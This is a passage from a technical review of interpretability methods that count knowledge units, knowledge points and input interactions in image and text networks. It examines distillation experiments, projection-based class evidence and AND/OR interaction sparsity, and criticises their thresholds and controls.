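| ResNet-50 | 43.02 | 42.15 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
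| ResNet-101 | 45.93 | 44.18 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-152 | 44.81 | 45.62 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The VGG-16 student had almost twice as many foreground units as its baseline and slightly fewer background units (8.73 against 11.27). It also reached its peak after much less weight movement (a mean of 0.64 against 2.38), and it kept a larger share of the foreground units it had picked up at some point (ρ of 0.66 against 0.50).

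In the ResNets, the differences almost disappear. The ResNet-152 baseline had 0.7 to 1.3 more foreground units than the student in all three fully connected layers, an exception that neither version of the paper discusses. One large exception on learning speed is the third fully connected layer of ResNet-50, where the student's weights moved about eight times as far as the baseline's before the peak. Cheng and colleagues attribute the failures on speed and detours to the shallowness of AlexNet and VGG-11, but that can't explain the ResNet-50 result.

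The paper reports 49 comparisons across all designs, layers and datasets. The student had more foreground units in 43 and a higher λ in 35, but fewer background units in only 29. On Pascal VOC, the student had more background units in 11 of 14 comparisons. The paper describes such cases as "very few" and attributes them to the teachers' training on ImageNet, which gave the teachers concepts for 1,000 categories, far more than the task needed. The student's larger foreground count is therefore well supported for AlexNet and the VGG networks, while its smaller background count is found mostly on the bird and mammal datasets.

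Small differences may also come from chance. Zhang and colleagues report two foreground-unit counts, 30.69 and 34.06, for the first fully connected layer of a VGG-11 that learned the bird data from a VGG-11 teacher. The corresponding baselines had 24.26 and 25.50. These apparently come from separate training runs, and neither version of the paper gives error bars. If two runs can differ by more than three units, the ResNet-152 result is better read as no difference than as a reversal. Several of the ResNet students' small leads are also better read as no difference. The 21-unit gap for VGG-16 is much too large to explain this way.

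The journal version also varied the settings for VGG-16 and VGG-19 on the birds. The VGG-16 student had 10.06 foreground units with a grid of 8 × 8 cells, 43.77 with 16 × 16 and 82.70 with 28 × 28, while the baseline had 6.47, 22.50 and 50.77. Raising *b* from 0.15 to 0.25 lowered the student's count from 54.53 to 34.73 and the baseline's from 26.43 to 19.90. At every setting, the student had more foreground units and a higher λ than the baseline. The finding about the background is less robust, because at *b* = 0.15 both the VGG-16 and VGG-19 students had more background units than their baselines (14.37 against 13.37 for VGG-16).

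### The teachers' extra data

All the teachers in these 49 comparisons had trained on ImageNet before training on the birds, mammals or everyday objects, while the baselines started from random weights. A student that copies such a teacher benefits indirectly from ImageNet's photographs, so the comparisons mix the effect of distillation with the effect of more data.

A smaller experiment in both versions of the paper helps separate the two. Its teacher was a VGG-16 trained from scratch on the same birds, but with data augmentation (altered copies of the training pictures). The table gives foreground units, with λ in brackets.

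| Layer | Baseline | Student of a teacher trained from scratch | Student of a teacher pre-trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fully connected | 22.50 (0.68) | 29.57 (0.75) | 43.77 (0.84) |
| Second | 23.31 (0.67) | 32.92 (0.75) | 36.83 (0.77) |
| Third | 23.26 (0.71) | 29.78 (0.63) | 32.32 (0.77) |

Without ImageNet, the student's lead over the baseline shrank from 21 units to 7 in the first layer. About 70% of the lead remained in the other two layers, but the student's λ fell below the baseline's in the third. On the mammals, the student of a teacher trained from scratch had slightly fewer foreground units than the baseline in the first layer (35.98 against 36.47). It had more in the second (42.74 against 36.35), where λ was equal. Distillation alone therefore seems to increase the count on the birds, though by much less than the headline figure for VGG-16. Some of the remaining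 lead may come from the teacher's augmented pictures.

Another experiment in the journal version supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, one pre-trained on ImageNet and the other starting from scratch. The pre-trained network gained foreground units faster and with fewer detours. The paper attributes both effects to distillation, but this experiment had no teacher. A baseline that also started from ImageNet weights would have been the natural control for the main comparisons.

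### What the journal version added

Zhang and colleagues left the entropy, the count and λ unchanged, and extended the experiments to convolutional layers, larger teachers, text and three-dimensional shapes. They also renamed the spread in learning speed, which the 2020 paper had called a standard deviation although its formula gives a variance.

In the last convolutional layer, the results on the birds resembled those for the fully connected layers. The VGG-16 student had 37.00 foreground units and the baseline had 25.94. Larger teachers seemed to increase the number of foreground units. In the first fully connected layer, a VGG-11 that copied a VGG-19 had 41.44, while one that copied another VGG-11 had 34.06.

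The results for the last convolutional layer on Tiny ImageNet were weaker. Zhang and colleagues report that the student averaged 3.9 more foreground units and 1.1 more background units than the baseline. They also say the student still had the higher λ, but their figures show this in four of six comparisons. The average gain in foreground units over all six is about 3.2 rather than 3.9, because the VGG-19 student had fewer foreground units than its baseline.

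The text experiments used BERT, a language model, with words as the units. People marked the words that mattered for the task as foreground, such as those related to the answer in a question-answering test. The student averaged 8.46 foreground units per example and the baseline 3.58. When the task was to classify a sentence as positive or negative, the averages were 1.31 and 0.68, so the network often had no more than one foreground unit in a sentence.

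One experiment produced the opposite of the main result. Four students learned only from a teacher's ten output values, for ten classes of everyday objects, and all four ended up with fewer foreground units than their baselines. For VGG-16, the student had 31.35 and the baseline had 35.09. Zhang and colleagues take this as confirmation that copying a small output mainly steers training towards easy examples. But the students that copied a bird classifier's 200 output values mostly gained units, and the paper counts this as support for its main hypothesis. There is no rule for where a small output ends and a large one begins, so either result can be interpreted as confirmation.

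### How the background average shifts the count

The cut-off for every cell in a photograph depends on the background, so the foreground count can change even if nothing about the foreground object does. In the second layer on the mammal images, the teacher trained from scratch had 38.76 foreground units and its student had 42.74, although the teacher should have had more. Cheng and colleagues attribute this exception to the teacher's higher average background entropy. But by their formula, a higher average raises the cut-off, so more cells fall below it and the count should go up.

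The explanation could still work if the teacher's entropies were also higher on the animals, and by a larger margin than on the background. In that case the foreground entropies would explain the low count, and the background entropies would have partly offset their effect. Or "larger" may be a mistake for "smaller". The journal version repeats the explanation unchanged.

The effect on λ is more serious. The next table keeps the noise levels of the four bird cells from the earlier example (4, 7, 8.5 and 11) and changes only the background.

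| Noise levels of branch, leaves, upper sky, lower sky | Cut-off | Foreground units | Background units | λ | Average entropy of background minus foreground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 10, 12, 14 (as before) | 8.2 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 6, 10, 20, 24 (sky matters less) | 10.7 | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 (whole background matters more) | 4.1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.36 |

In the second row, the layer has discarded more of the sky. That should improve its score, but the higher cut-off turns the leaves into a background unit, so λ falls. In the third row, the layer is more sensitive to every part of the background than to the wing, belly or tail. Since all the background cells are alike, none is below the background average, and λ reaches its maximum of 1. A network that relied on the whole scene behind the bird could therefore get a perfect score for quality.

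The last column gives the difference between the two average entropies. *Quantification and Analysis of Layer-wise and Pixel-wise Information Discarding* had proposed a similar measure, called concentration, which is how much more information the layer discards from the background than from the foreground. On the invented figures, this difference ranks the three cases in the opposite order from λ, which is the order one would want. The example shows only that λ can rank cases in the wrong order. How often it does so in trained networks would depend on how evenly they respond to the background.

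### Foreground as a stand-in for relevance

Using λ as a measure of quality assumes that foreground units are relevant and background units are not. Cheng and colleagues say this is usually true statistically, and Zhang and colleagues say the foreground is generally supposed to be crucial. Neither group tests the assumption, for example by covering the background units and measuring how much accuracy falls. It can fail on the background, where bark may help identify a woodpecker, and on the bird itself. If the photographs of one species came from a ringing station, the network could use the metal ring on the leg as a shortcut, and a unit on the ring would raise λ.

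The cropping makes the test easier to pass. For training and testing on the birds, the researchers cropped each photograph to the box around the bird, which removes most of the habitat and with it many of the shortcuts that a quality measure should detect. The mammal photographs had no outlines, so everything inside the box counted as foreground, including the grass between an animal's legs. The mammal crops were 1.5 times as wide and high as the box, so the foreground covered about 44% of the picture, and units scattered at random would have produced a λ of about 0.44. The comparable figure for the birds would be the average share of the crop that the bird fills. Without it, a λ of 0.68 is hard to judge.

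The experiment with three-dimensional shapes avoids most of this. Zhang and colleagues made the background by attaching 500 points from randomly chosen other objects to each shape, so the background contained almost no information about the right class. The results here were less favourable to the hypothesis. The students had more foreground points than the baselines in five of eight comparisons and a higher λ in five. In the second layer of one network, DGCNN, the baseline had 119.08 foreground points and the student had 54.25. The teachers had again learned from more data, ten times as much as the students and baselines.

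λ does not seem to measure the quality of a network's features in general, because it can be higher for a less accurate design. On the birds, the AlexNet students had the highest λ, between 0.89 and 0.92, while the ResNet students had between 0.77 and 0.85. Yet AlexNet was 16 percentage points less accurate than a ResNet in Liang and colleagues' bird experiment. AlexNet's stricter threshold does not explain its high λ, because the VGG-16 baseline, with the same *b* of 0.25, had a λ of 0.68, against 0.81 for the AlexNet baseline.

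Zhang and colleagues present a correlation between λ and accuracy, using points from student networks at different epochs of their training on bird images. Accuracy rises during training, and so does almost anything else that the network gradually learns. The correlation therefore shows that λ and accuracy increase together as a student trains, but it doesn't show whether a finished network with a higher λ is better than one with a lower λ.

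## Image regions that separate the classes

A layer can keep a lot of detail about a patch that doesn't help tell the classes apart. Li and colleagues raise this objection to the entropy-based count. They count a region as a "knowledge point" only if its features favour one class strongly enough. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they judge quality by the photograph's true label rather than the foreground, so nobody has to outline the object.

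### An arrow for every region

Li and colleagues multiply each of the 196 regional features in conv5_3 by a 3 × 512 matrix Λ, which gives a three-dimensional vector. Each class has a direction in the same space. The vector's length is meant to show how much the region matters for the classification, and its direction is meant to show which class the region supports.

To turn an arrow into class probabilities, they use the von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve for directions. Imagine arrows that start at the centre of a globe and end on its surface. Each class has a favourite point on the surface, and arrows become rarer with distance from it. For an arrow at angle θ to the favourite direction, the probability density is proportional to

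exp(κ × cos θ)

The number κ is the concentration. At κ = 0, all directions are equally likely, and at very high values nearly all arrows end near the favourite point. The density at the favourite point is about 7 times the density on the opposite side of the globe when κ = 1, and about 400 times when κ = 3.

The standard distribution ignores an arrow's length, but Li and colleagues make κ grow with it. They do this because they assume that every measured feature is a clean feature plus random noise. The same noise turns a short arrow much further than a long one, so a short arrow's direction is weak evidence. To find the κ for a given length, they draw 10,000 clean arrows, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each, and measure how widely the resulting directions spread. If the clean arrows all point the same way, their formula gives a κ of about 1.7 for arrows of length 1,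 4.6 for length 2 and 9.4 for length 3.

### Fitting the arrows to the network

Li and colleagues estimate the class directions from whole photographs. For each photograph, they take the feature just before the last fully connected layer and project it to a single arrow, *g*. They then alternate between two steps. In the first, they keep the projection fixed and look for the class directions and class frequencies that make the arrows most likely. In the second, they keep those directions and frequencies fixed and adjust the projection until the class probabilities computed from the arrows resemble the network's output. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

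Li and colleagues train a separate projection, Λ, for the regions, using two losses. The similarity loss encourages two photographs to have similar regional arrows if the network gives them similar outputs. For each region of the second photograph, the method finds the most similar region of the first and computes the likelihood of one region's arrow under a von Mises-Fisher distribution centred on the other's. It raises each likelihood to the power *w*, the importance of the region, and multiplies the results over all regions. The loss is the divergence between the similarities calculated in this way and those calculated from the network's outputs.

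This loss alone would leave the regional arrows unrelated to the class directions. The alignment loss therefore turns each regional arrow *h*ᵣ towards the arrow *g* of its own photograph:

alignment loss = −(average over photographs of the sum of *w*ᵣ × cos(*g*, *h*ᵣ) over all regions *r*)

The total loss is the similarity loss plus 0.1 times the alignment loss. The alignment loss depends only on angles, so the similarity loss alone determines each arrow's length.

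Both losses use the importance *w* of each region. Li and colleagues estimate it beforehand from the original 512-number features. They choose the weights with which a photograph's regions best reproduce the network's similarities between photographs, and fit a weight for each channel at the same time. All weights are zero or positive, and within each photograph the region weights add up to 1, as do the channel weights. For conv5_3, this means fitting 196 + 512 = 708 weights for each photograph.

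### When a region counts

For a regional arrow *h*, the probability of class *c* is

p(*c*) = π_c × exp(κ × cos(*h*, μ_c)) / (the sum of the same expression over all classes)

Here μ_c is the direction of the class, π_c is its overall frequency, and κ depends on the length of *h*. A region is a knowledge point if its highest class probability exceeds a threshold τ, which Li and colleagues set to 0.4. A knowledge point is reliable if its most probable class is the true label. The quality measure is the ratio of reliable knowledge points to all knowledge points.

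If there are ten equally frequent classes, and an arrow has a cosine of 0.9 with "cat" and 0 with each of the other nine, the probability of "cat" is exp(0.9κ) / (exp(0.9κ) + 9).

| κ | exp(0.9κ) | Probability of "cat" | Knowledge point at τ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.46 | 0.21 | no |
| 2 | 6.05 | 0.40 | yes, by a hair |
| 3 | 14.88 | 0.62 | yes |

The arrow points the same way in all three rows, so only its length determines whether the region is counted. A counted region is reliable if the photograph shows a cat and unreliable if it shows a dog. When the classes are equally frequent, the class with the highest cosine ranks first whatever the arrow's length, so length does not affect whether a counted region is reliable.

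A threshold below one half also admits regions that barely distinguish between two classes. At κ = 4, an arrow with a cosine of 0.90 with "cat" and 0.88 with "dog" gives the two classes probabilities of 0.47 and 0.43. It separates cats and dogs from the other eight classes but barely from each other. The method still counts it as one knowledge point, which is reliable in a picture of a cat and unreliable in a picture of a dog.

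### Counts in training and across layers

Li and colleagues applied the projection to VGG-16, ResNet-34 and MobileNet-V2 with pictures from Tiny ImageNet, to a ResNet-50 with objects from COCO, and to a ResNet-34 with the bird photographs. They used ten classes from each dataset. The counts are for VGG-16 and ResNet-34 on Tiny ImageNet, where the ten classes were bridge, bus, car, cat, desk, dog, frog, iPod, lifeboat and orange.

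In VGG-16, the number of knowledge points and the number of reliable ones rose during training in all three layers that they counted. At the end, the share of reliable points was higher in later layers:

| Layer of VGG-16 | Reliable knowledge points | Unreliable knowledge points |
|---|---|---|
| conv3_3 | 32.98% | 67.02% |
| conv4_3 | 45.88% | 54.12% |
| conv5_3 | 62.94% | 37.06% |

With ten equally frequent classes, regions that favoured a class at random would favour the right one 10% of the time, so even conv3_3 does much better than chance. But in conv5_3, more than a third of the regions that favour a class favour a wrong one. ResNet-34 also had a higher share of reliable regions in its later layers. When Li and colleagues traced the reliable regions of conv5_3 back through VGG-16, the same regions did not favour any class in early layers.

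*Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) proves, under mild assumptions, that each layer of a deep linear network draws the features of the same class closer together and moves different classes further apart. Its experiments show similar patterns in nonlinear networks. These results make the trend in the table plausible, but they don't confirm the count of regions because they concern whole inputs.

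The interpretation of the trend is less certain. Li and colleagues see it as increasing quality, with the network building discriminative patterns out of non-discriminative ones. But part of the lower share in conv3_3 comes from how little of the picture each region covers. A position in conv3_3 can draw on a patch only 40 pixels wide, compared with 92 pixels in conv4_3 and 196 in conv5_3, and a person who saw a 40-pixel patch of fur would often confuse a cat with a dog too. A layer can therefore have a low share and still work well.

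### Checks on length and importance

Li and colleagues tested whether the length of the whole-photograph arrow *g* reflects the network's confidence. They correlated it with the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when confidence is low. The correlation was between −0.84 and −0.95 across the five combinations of network and dataset. It was between −0.56 and −0.81 for principal component analysis, a standard projection that ignores the network's output, and between −0.77 and −0.89 for DRPR, an earlier method that also uses the probabilities. Li and colleagues had trained the arrows to reproduce those same class probabilities, so the result checks that the fit worked but is weak evidence for anything more.

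Li and colleagues compared the region weights *w* with Shapley values. A region's Shapley value is its contribution to the network's output, averaged over every possible order of adding the regions one at a time. Shapley values come from outside the fitted model, so this is the most independent of the checks. However, Li and colleagues show only a few heat maps, in which the two measures look alike, and give no correlation, so it is hard to tell how often the measures differ.

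The reported correlation between the length of the regional arrows and *w* averaged between 0.76 and 0.82. Its standard deviation across photographs was as high as 0.18, so the agreement was much weaker in some photographs. Some agreement was likely anyway, because *w* is used to train Λ and both quantities serve to reproduce the same similarities between photographs.

### Attacked pictures

An adversarial attack changes a picture too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make the network pick a wrong class. Li and colleagues attacked VGG-16 in 20 small steps and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 1/255 of its range. They then compared the regional arrows before and after the attack.

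After an attack, they selected the regions that favoured the new, wrong class with a probability above 0.4. Most of these regions had given the original class a low probability before the attack. In conv5_3, they also traced four kinds of change for pictures of dogs that the network came to classify as cats:

- Some dog regions turned directly into cat regions.
- Others first lost their evidence for "dog" and then gained evidence for "cat".
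- Some regions that had mattered little became strong cat regions.
- Some dog regions simply lost their importance.

Li and colleagues conclude that attacks mainly affect unreliable regional features in high layers. They use "unreliable" more loosely here than in their definition, where an unreliable knowledge point strongly favours a wrong class. Here the word covers regions that gave the original class a low probability, and such regions may not have favoured any class.

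The finding may also be weak evidence about attacks. In the plots for VGG-16, the counts reach only about 40 knowledge points per picture. If these come from all 196 positions, at least three quarters of the regions were not knowledge points for the original class. An attack that took over regions at random would then also mostly take over regions that had mattered little. Showing that attacks prefer such regions would require comparing the selected regions with a random sample from the same pictures.

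The arrows changed most in the later layers, such as conv5_3. Li and colleagues define the change in direction as the average cosine between the old and new arrows. The cosine falls as the change grows, so they presumably plotted one minus the cosine. The larger change in later layers is plausible but not surprising, because the attack starts as a tiny change in the pixels and ends as a different class, so the difference has to grow somewhere in the network.

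### Teachers and students

For the distillation experiment, Li and colleagues trained two VGG-16 students to copy a VGG-16 teacher, one by matching the output of the teacher's conv5_3 layer and the other by matching the output of its second-to-last fully connected layer. They then counted knowledge points in conv3_3, conv4_3 and conv5_3 of all three networks. The students usually had fewer reliable knowledge points than the teacher, and the student that copied the fully connected layer had far fewer than the one that copied conv5_3.

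This is consistent with the group's earlier finding that students tend to have more units than baselines, because a student can fall short of its teacher and still do better than a network trained without one. The experiment had no baseline, so it can't show whether copying the teacher increased or reduced the number of reliable points.

Li and colleagues also conclude that a student learns fewer reliable points in layers further from the copied layer. They base this on two students, one of which was trained specifically to reproduce conv5_3, so its advantage in that layer is no surprise. They don't report repeated runs with different seeds, so it is unclear how much of the differences in conv3_3 and conv4_3 is due to chance.

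As further evidence, the researchers compare the students' regional arrows in conv5_3 with the teacher's and find larger differences for the student that copied the fully connected layer. This comparison depends on the axes. Rotating all of a network's arrows and class directions together leaves the fit unchanged, so the angle between a student's arrow and a teacher's arrow is meaningful only if both projections use the same class directions. The paper does not explain how the researchers ensured this.

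### A threshold that depends on the number of classes

Li and colleagues used only ten classes because the pictures of the arrows would be hard to read with many more. The number of classes also affects the count. In the next table, the arrow is the one from the earlier example, with a cosine of 0.9 with one class and 0 with all others, and only the number of equally frequent classes changes.

| Number of classes | Highest probability at κ = 2 | κ needed to exceed τ = 0.4 |
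|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.86 | none, every region counts |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1.99 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 5.43 |

With two classes, one of them always has a probability of at least 0.5, so even an arrow of length zero would count as a knowledge point. An arrow that just qualifies among ten classes would be far below the threshold among all 200 bird species. The fit might offset some of this difference by producing longer arrows for 200 classes, but nothing ensures that it would offset all of it. Counts for ten and 200 classes are therefore not comparable at the same τ.

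Li and colleagues say they chose a threshold of 0.4 to balance the number of knowledge points against how well the points separate the classes. They don't report counts for other thresholds, so it is unknown whether their comparisons would hold at 0.3 or 0.6.

The projections also have only three dimensions, where at most six directions can all be 90 degrees or more apart, so with ten classes some directions have to be closer together. In the fitted projections, "cat" lies near "dog" and "bus" near "lifeboat", which Li and colleagues attribute to similar meanings. This sensibly explains which classes are neighbours, but some classes would have to be neighbours anyway. Projecting to more dimensions would let the directions spread further apart, but the results could no longer be pictured directly.

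### Equal lengths for unequal layers

Before comparing layers, Li and colleagues rescale the arrows so that their average length in every layer equals that in conv5_3. They also shrink the larger maps of earlier layers to 14 by 14 positions. They argue that the same threshold is then fair for every layer, because all layers have the same number of regions, the same average arrow length and the same similarities to reproduce.

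Rescaling is a problem because length was supposed to measure importance. Suppose the arrows in an early layer are on average half as long as those in conv5_3 because its regions contain less information about the class. An arrow of length 1 with the cosines from the example would have a highest probability of about 0.35 and would not count as a knowledge point. Rescaling would double its length to 2 and raise that probability to about 0.87. The early layer would gain knowledge points without containing any more information about the classes.

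Differences between layers in the number of knowledge points are therefore hard to interpret. Rescaling affects the reliable share less, because it does not change which class an arrow is closest to. But rescaling can still shift the share by adding regions that would otherwise be too weak to count.

### Arrows trained to agree with the output

The method trains a projection to bring out the class evidence in the layer rather than reading it directly, and the training target is the network's own output. The alignment loss turns each region towards the direction of its whole photograph, which follows the class probabilities that the network gives. If the network recognises a cat, the training turns every region of the photograph towards "cat", including the wall behind the cat, as far as a single matrix for all regions allows.

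The training favours reliable regions in photographs that the network classifies correctly and unreliable regions in those it gets wrong. A more accurate network should therefore tend to have a higher reliable share even if its regions are no better, which limits what we can learn from the share beyond the network's accuracy. A background shortcut can also make a region reliable, as long as it leads to the right label.

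The fit can create only a limited amount of evidence. For conv5_3, Λ has 1,536 weights, and the same weights apply to every region of every photograph, so the projection can't memorise individual pictures. Conv4_3 also has 512 channels, and so the same number of weights, but its reliable share is 17 percentage points lower, so the size of the projection doesn't explain the difference between these two layers. Conv3_3 has only 256 channels, so its projection has half as many weights, which may account for part of its lower share.

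A similar problem arises with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a layer's features. A probe can succeed by using information in the layer that the network ignores. For a later count by Zhang's group, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) train a linear classifier on each layer in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*. They refer to known limitations of such classifiers and propose remedies. For the 2021 count, a useful control would have been to fit Λ to a network with random weights below the layer in question, or to outputs shuffled between photographs. Without such a control, it is unclear how many knowledge points the fitting would produce by itself.

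One advantage of the fit over Network Dissection is that it can count class evidence spread over many channels, because Λ can combine channels freely. Rotating the channels would barely affect the projection itself, but it could change the importance weights, because the method estimates a separate weight for each channel.

### Later uses

No other group appears to have published a replication of the count. *Towards General and Efficient Active Learning* (Xie, Tomizuka and Zhan, 2021) comes closest to a later use, adopting the idea that a regional feature consists of a clean part and Gaussian noise. Active learning means choosing which unlabelled pictures people should label so that a model learns the most from them. Xie and colleagues take the regions of each picture that get the most attention in a pretrained vision transformer, group them into five clusters, and average each cluster to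 reduce the noise. They then choose pictures whose clusters differ from those already chosen.

In the object-detection test with 3,000 chosen pictures, the detector scored 65.35 with five clusters per picture and 64.90 with one. With 7,000 pictures, the scores were 71.76 and 71.02. Regional features seem to keep some useful detail that a single vector per picture loses, though the gain is small. The experiment uses neither the threshold nor the reliable share, so it does not test whether the count is sound.

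Zhang's group has since turned to a different unit. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues criticised earlier methods that match units with annotated concepts or learn patterns from data, because these methods don't mathematically guarantee a boundary for each concept. The criticism also applies to the 2021 count, whose unit is whatever lies under one position of the map, so a large cat can produce many knowledge points and a small one only a few.

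The 2021 method also treats regions as independent, multiplying their separate likelihoods and ignoring how they are arranged. A bird species may share its head with one species and its wing with another, so that only the combination of head and wing identifies it. Neither region alone favours one class, so the layer could hold all the information needed to identify the species and still have no knowledge points. Cheng and colleagues count such joint effects directly.

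## Interactions between parts of the input

Researchers measure an interaction, such as the joint effect of a bird's head and wing, by masking parts of a photograph and recording how the class score changes. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues extended this method from a network's output to its intermediate layers.

### Masking patches and comparing scores

The output *v* is the log odds of the correct class, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the network's probability for that class. To mask a patch, Cheng and colleagues replace it with its average value over all pictures. Here are invented outputs for a photograph with two patches:

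| Visible patches | Output *v* | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.50 |
| head | 1 | 0.73 |
| wing | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| head and wing | 3 | 0.95 |

The AND interaction of a set *S* of patches is an alternating sum:

I_and(*S*) = sum over all subsets *T* of *S* of (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) × *v*(*T*)

Here *v*(*T*) is the output when only the patches in *T* are visible, and |*S*| and |*T*| are the numbers of patches in *S* and *T*. For head and wing together, the sum is 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.5. The formula also gives 1 for the head alone and 0.5 for the wing alone, and the three effects add up to the full output of 3. The order of an interaction is the number of patches in it, so the interaction between head and wing has order 2. An interaction between two patches is negative if together they raise the output by less than the sum of their separate gains.

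The results depend on the scale used for the output. The head and wing pair has the strongest of the three effects when the output is measured in log odds, but the weakest when it is measured in probabilities (0.10, compared with 0.23 for the head and 0.12 for the wing). Cheng and colleagues use log odds but note that other choices are possible.

For any set of visible patches, the output equals the sum of the interactions among those patches, plus the output when everything is masked. The group calls this universal matching and cites it as a guarantee that the explanation is faithful. But the match alone shows nothing about the network. It holds for any function, even one that assigns random numbers to the masked pictures, because it only rewrites 2^*n* outputs as 2^*n* interactions, where *n* is the number of patches. It is more interesting to ask how few interactions are enough for a close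 match.

### When either part is enough

Suppose a red crown or a barred back is enough to identify the woodpecker, so that the output is 2 whether one or both are visible and 0 when neither is. AND interactions describe this awkwardly, with 2 for the crown, 2 for the back and −2 for the pair. An OR interaction takes effect when at least one of its patches is visible, so a single one with a strength of 2 describes the case fully. Its formula is

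I_or(*S*) = −(sum over all subsets *T* of *S* of (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) × the output when only *T* is masked)

For crown and back, this gives −(2 − 2 − 2 + 0) = 2.

A network can contain both kinds, so Cheng and colleagues split every output into an AND part, 0.5*v* + γ, and an OR part, 0.5*v* − γ. Each masked version of the picture has its own adjustable γ. They fit these values to minimise the total strength of all interactions, the sum of their absolute values. In the example, an even split with γ = 0 gives AND interactions of 1, 1 and −1 and an OR interaction of 1, for a total of 4. Moving everything to the OR part lowers the total to 2 and leaves one interaction instead of four.

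### How many interactions stand out

Cheng and colleagues call an interaction salient if it is more than 5% as strong as the strongest one, and treat the rest as noise. They counted salient interactions in networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes).

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures examined | 100 | 30 |
| Patches per picture | 10, each 3 × 3 pixels, on the digit | 12, each 4 × 4 pixels, drawn at random from the central area |
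| Share of the picture that the patches cover | 11% | 19% |
| Possible sets of patches | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Salient AND and OR interactions per picture | about 21.8 | about 45.6 |

Each set of patches can have both an AND and an OR interaction, and only about 1% of these possible interactions were salient on MNIST and 0.6% on CIFAR-10. The counts for the two datasets are not comparable because the number of patches differs.

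The paper defines the threshold in two ways. The main text sets it at 5% of the strongest interaction in a layer and doesn't mention a maximum over pictures. The appendix takes the maximum over all pictures examined, so one picture with an unusually strong interaction lowers the counts for all the others.

The claim that few interactions are salient also has a theoretical basis. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, proved it for AND interactions under three conditions, which *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) writes out as follows:

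- The network has no interactions above some order *M*.
- The average output over all pictures with *k* visible patches rises with *k*.
- The average output does not fall too fast as more patches are masked. With *k*′ patches visible instead of *k*, it must keep at least (*k*′/*k*)^*p* of its gain over the fully masked picture, for some positive constant *p*.

If *p* is 2, for example, a picture with half the patches visible must keep a quarter of the gain on average. Under these conditions, the number of salient interactions grows roughly like *n*^*p* rather than 2^*n*, and the group usually finds *p* between 1.5 and 2. The constant factor is unspecified, so this growth rate doesn't give the number of interactions for ten patches.

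The first condition alone limits the number of interactions. If no interaction involves more than two of ten patches, at most 55 sets of patches can have one. The group considers the condition common because very high-order interactions usually represent overfitted patterns, which fit the training data but do not carry over to new data. The condition is therefore less certain to hold for a network that has overfitted.

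Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to check whether a real network fully meets the conditions. They also write in the main text that nobody has proved sparsity for AND and OR interactions together. However, they argue in the appendix that the proof extends to OR interactions, since an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the masked and visible patches swapped. This argument requires the conditions to hold for the swapped outputs after the fit has split them, which the original three conditions do not ensure.

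### Interactions in the intermediate layers

Cheng and colleagues get a class score from an intermediate layer by freezing the network and training a linear classifier on the layer's features to do the same task. They use the classifier's log odds in place of *v*, then mask the same patches as before and compute interactions for every layer. Interactions are defined on patches of the image, so they can be compared between layers even when the layers' channels don't correspond.

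For each order, they compare a layer with the network's final output. If an interaction is salient in both and has the same sign, the smaller of the two strengths counts as overlap. Whatever strength remains in the earlier layer counts as forgotten, and whatever remains in the output counts as new. This invented example uses three AND interactions of order 2:

| Interaction | Middle layer | Final output | Overlap | Forgotten | New |
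|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| head and wing | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| head and branch | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| crown and back | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total strength | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Completeness is the overlap divided by the total strength in the final output, here 0.58. Redundancy is the forgotten strength divided by the total strength in the earlier layer, here 0.44. Both measures add up strengths, so they can change even when the number of salient interactions stays the same.

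Cheng and colleagues applied this to a seven-layer fully connected network, a VGG-11 and a ResNet-20 on the two picture collections, and to two versions of BERT that classified film-review sentences as positive or negative. For most interactions, redundancy rose and then fell through the layers. Completeness began to rise in early layers, but for high-order interactions it was still not high in late layers. They conclude that early and middle layers pick up most of the interactions the network needs and many it doesn't, and that later layers mainly remove the unneeded ones.

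The pattern is clearest in the BERT models, whose middle layers gained many redundant interactions that the late layers dropped. But according to the paper's appendix, the fully connected network and VGG-11 gradually learned the final interactions on CIFAR-10 without producing redundant ones. The fully connected network also produced few redundant interactions on two tabular datasets.

Calling an interaction "forgotten" also implies that the network once used it. Like any probe, the added classifier may detect an interaction that no later layer uses, which would look the same as one the network had used and then discarded.

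Cheng and colleagues reply to several objections about these added classifiers. They chose a linear classifier to study the information in a layer that is directly usable for classification, not everything a more powerful classifier could extract. They also train it on the network's own training data and find that neighbouring layers give similar interactions. To the objection that the classifier may use information the network does not use, they reply that middle layers do learn redundant features, which later layers discard. This reply assumes the interpretation that the objection questions. One could test that interpretation by removing the supposedly redundant information from the middle layer and checking whether the network's output changes.

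### Overlap between networks and stability under noise

Salience measures only how strong an interaction is. Cheng and colleagues use two further tests to judge whether interactions of a given order are reliable.

In the first test, two networks with different designs but the same task process the same picture. For each order, the researchers take the salient interactions from one late intermediate layer of each network and calculate the IoU of the two sets. In the second test, they add slight random noise to the input many times. An interaction's stability is the size of its mean effect divided by the standard deviation of its effect. Low-order interactions scored higher on both tests, in image classifiers and in language networks.

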